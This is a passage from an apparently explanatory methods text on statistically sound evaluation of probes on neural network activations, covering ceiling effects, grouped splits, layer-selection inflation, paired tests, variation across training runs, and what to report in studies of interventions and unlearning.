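A probe can't score above 100 percent, so the readout gap can't exceed 100 minus output accuracy. Lu and colleagues found a gap of 20.8 points in Qwen3-14B and 32.3 points in the tuned Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-14B's output accuracy was 79.2 percent and its best probe scored 100 percent, so its gap was the largest possible. Its smaller gap therefore doesn't show that it uses more of the available information than Qwen3-0.6B does.

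High scores can also hide damage. If an intervention moves two classes closer together without making them overlap, probe accuracy may be 100 percent both before and after. Researchers can reveal the difference by fitting the probes on fewer examples, using a harder label such as dog breed, or comparing the probes' losses on held-out items. The loss keeps changing after accuracy reaches 100 percent, but it also depends on the penalty, so tuning it becomes even more important.

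### Shared clues and the choice of layer

Lu and colleagues' probes still used the verb as a shortcut when one sentence was held out at a time. On sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", a probe on the base version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.7 percent with single sentences held out, but 25.0 percent when they held out all sentences with the same verb.

If an intervention destroys the grammatical information but leaves the verb's identity intact, a probe that relies on verbs shared between the training and test sets will score well both before and after the intervention, hiding the damage. Researchers should therefore put all items with the same verb, author or source document on the same side of the train-test split, and use that split for both models.

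Splitting by group can also change the chance level, which may explain a score as low as 25 percent. The eight German sentences of the "promised" type all use the same verb. Holding out that verb leaves 16 sentences of this type and 24 of the other for fitting the probe, so a probe that learned only which type is more common would get all eight wrong. Giving both types equal total weight during fitting removes this bias.

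Choosing the best layer after seeing the test scores inflates the result. Lu and colleagues compared every layer and five combinations of token positions, or 200 probes for a 40-layer model. If all 200 gave random, independent answers on 48 two-way items, the best would still score about 70 percent on average. Probes at neighboring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller but not negligible. The best probes for both Gemma-4 models and the tuned Llama-3.2-1B scored between 60 and 67 percent.

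For the before-and-after test, the experimenter can choose the last layer in advance. A study that searches for the best layer should choose it without using the test items, as Mendi and Bent did.

### How many items are enough?

The 48 sentences in the grammar study are translations of 16 sets of material into three languages. A model that fails on one sentence may well fail on its translations, so the 48 results provide less evidence than 48 unrelated ones would. Lu and colleagues accounted for this with a *cluster bootstrap*. They drew 16 translation groups at random, with repeats allowed, recalculated the accuracy, and did this 10,000 times. The resulting 95 percent confidence intervals were 23 to 42 percentage points wide, and many of the differences between their models are smaller than that.

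Even a large dataset can have too few test images in a single class to measure its accuracy precisely. For a true accuracy p and n independent images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 75 percent accuracy on the 100 test images of a CIFAR-100 class, this is 4.3 points, so a 95 percent interval extends about 8.5 points in each direction. Gao and colleagues averaged over five forgotten classes, which reduces this error, but the standard deviation across classes was often above 10 points and was 16.12 for SalUn.

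Much of this variation cancels out when researchers compare two probes on the same items. A difficult image is likely to lower both scores, so the useful evidence about how the probes differ comes from the items on which they disagree. In this invented example, one probe reads a network before an intervention and the other afterwards, both on the same 1,000 test images.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
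|---|---|---|
| Right before | 885 | 35 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 65 |

Accuracy falls from 92.0 to 90.0 percent. If the two scores came from separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.92 × 0.08/1000 + 0.90 × 0.10/1000) = 0.0128

and the 95 percent interval would run from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 4.5. For paired results, only the 35 losses and 15 gains matter:

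√(35 + 15 − (35 − 15)²/1000)/1000 = 0.0070

The interval now runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a loss of 3.4. *McNemar's test* makes the same comparison by calculating how often 50 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 35 to 15. This happens about 0.7 percent of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

With only 48 items, even a drop of several right answers may not be significant on this test. After instruction tuning, the best probe on Qwen3-0.6B fell from 45 right answers to 40. The evidence for a real drop is strongest if the probe lost five items and gained none. Even then, the p-value is the probability that five coin tosses all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. If the probe also gained some items, the evidence is weaker, even before accounting for the related translations and the choice of the best layer.

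The growth of the readout gap needs its own confidence interval. For each item, the experimenter can score the probe and the output as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, before and after the intervention, and subtract the output score from the probe score each time. The average change in this difference across all items is the growth of the gap. Resampling whole items, or whole groups of related items, gives an interval for this growth and keeps each item's four scores together.

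### Different training runs

A paired test on many items can show that two particular networks differ, but not that the intervention would have the same effect on another network, because training also depends on random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

Mendi and Bent trained their language model three times with the same reward and different random seeds. Each time, they measured how strongly its decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning, compared with meaningless filler. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was significant by McNemar's test (p = 0.020, 0.0015 and 0.00000025), although the second had the opposite sign from the others. The test results were correct for the individual models but didn't measure variation between runs. Treating each run as one observation gives an average of +0.029, with a 95 percent interval from about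 −0.20 to +0.26.

More test items wouldn't narrow that interval much, because they don't reduce the variation between runs. Refitting the probe with new seeds doesn't address that variation either. Lu and colleagues fitted each probe three times, and the scores for one Gemma-4 model were 60.4, 47.9 and 62.5 percent. That spread comes from the probe's training alone, since the language model stayed the same.

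Comparing retrained networks with one another can show how much retraining itself varies. Yong and colleagues compared the activations of all 45 pairs of their ten retrained networks to find the normal range of similarity. They estimated the uncertainty of this range by resampling the networks rather than the pairs, since each network appears in nine pairs. For centered kernel alignment on the forgotten class, the range was 0.777 to 0.836. They judged an unlearned network inconsistent with retraining if its similarity fell outside at least 95 percent of the resampled ranges.

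They didn't do the same for probe accuracy. Their paper gives a single probe score for retraining, so we can't tell whether SCRUB's 0.88-point difference from it is within normal variation. With probe scores from all ten networks, a simple check would be possible. If the scores have average m and standard deviation s and are roughly normally distributed, a new retrained network should fall within

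m ± 2.37s

about 95 percent of the time. If s were 3 points, for example, any score within about 7 points of the average would be consistent with retraining. This describes one new network. To evaluate an unlearning method in general, researchers should also apply it to several original networks.

The 4.55-point standard deviation reported by Gao and colleagues can't serve as s in this formula. Each of their ten retrained networks lacked a different class, so the figure combines differences between classes with differences between training runs.

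### What to report

- The network's starting weights, training settings and number of training runs
- The layer, token position and input text, and whether a model wrote any of that text
- The probe's optimizer, learning rate, number of passes and penalty, and how the researchers standardized the activations and tuned the probe
- The number of fitting, validation and test items, how the researchers selected them, and which related items they kept together
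- The options open to the probe and to the model, with the score of a shuffled-label probe as the floor
- All four accuracies on the same test items, and the number of items that only the head or only the probe got right
- Probe accuracy on a reference model, with the same probe settings
- How many layers and settings the researchers tried, and which data they used to choose among them
- Paired confidence intervals across items, the spread across training runs, and what each "±" measures
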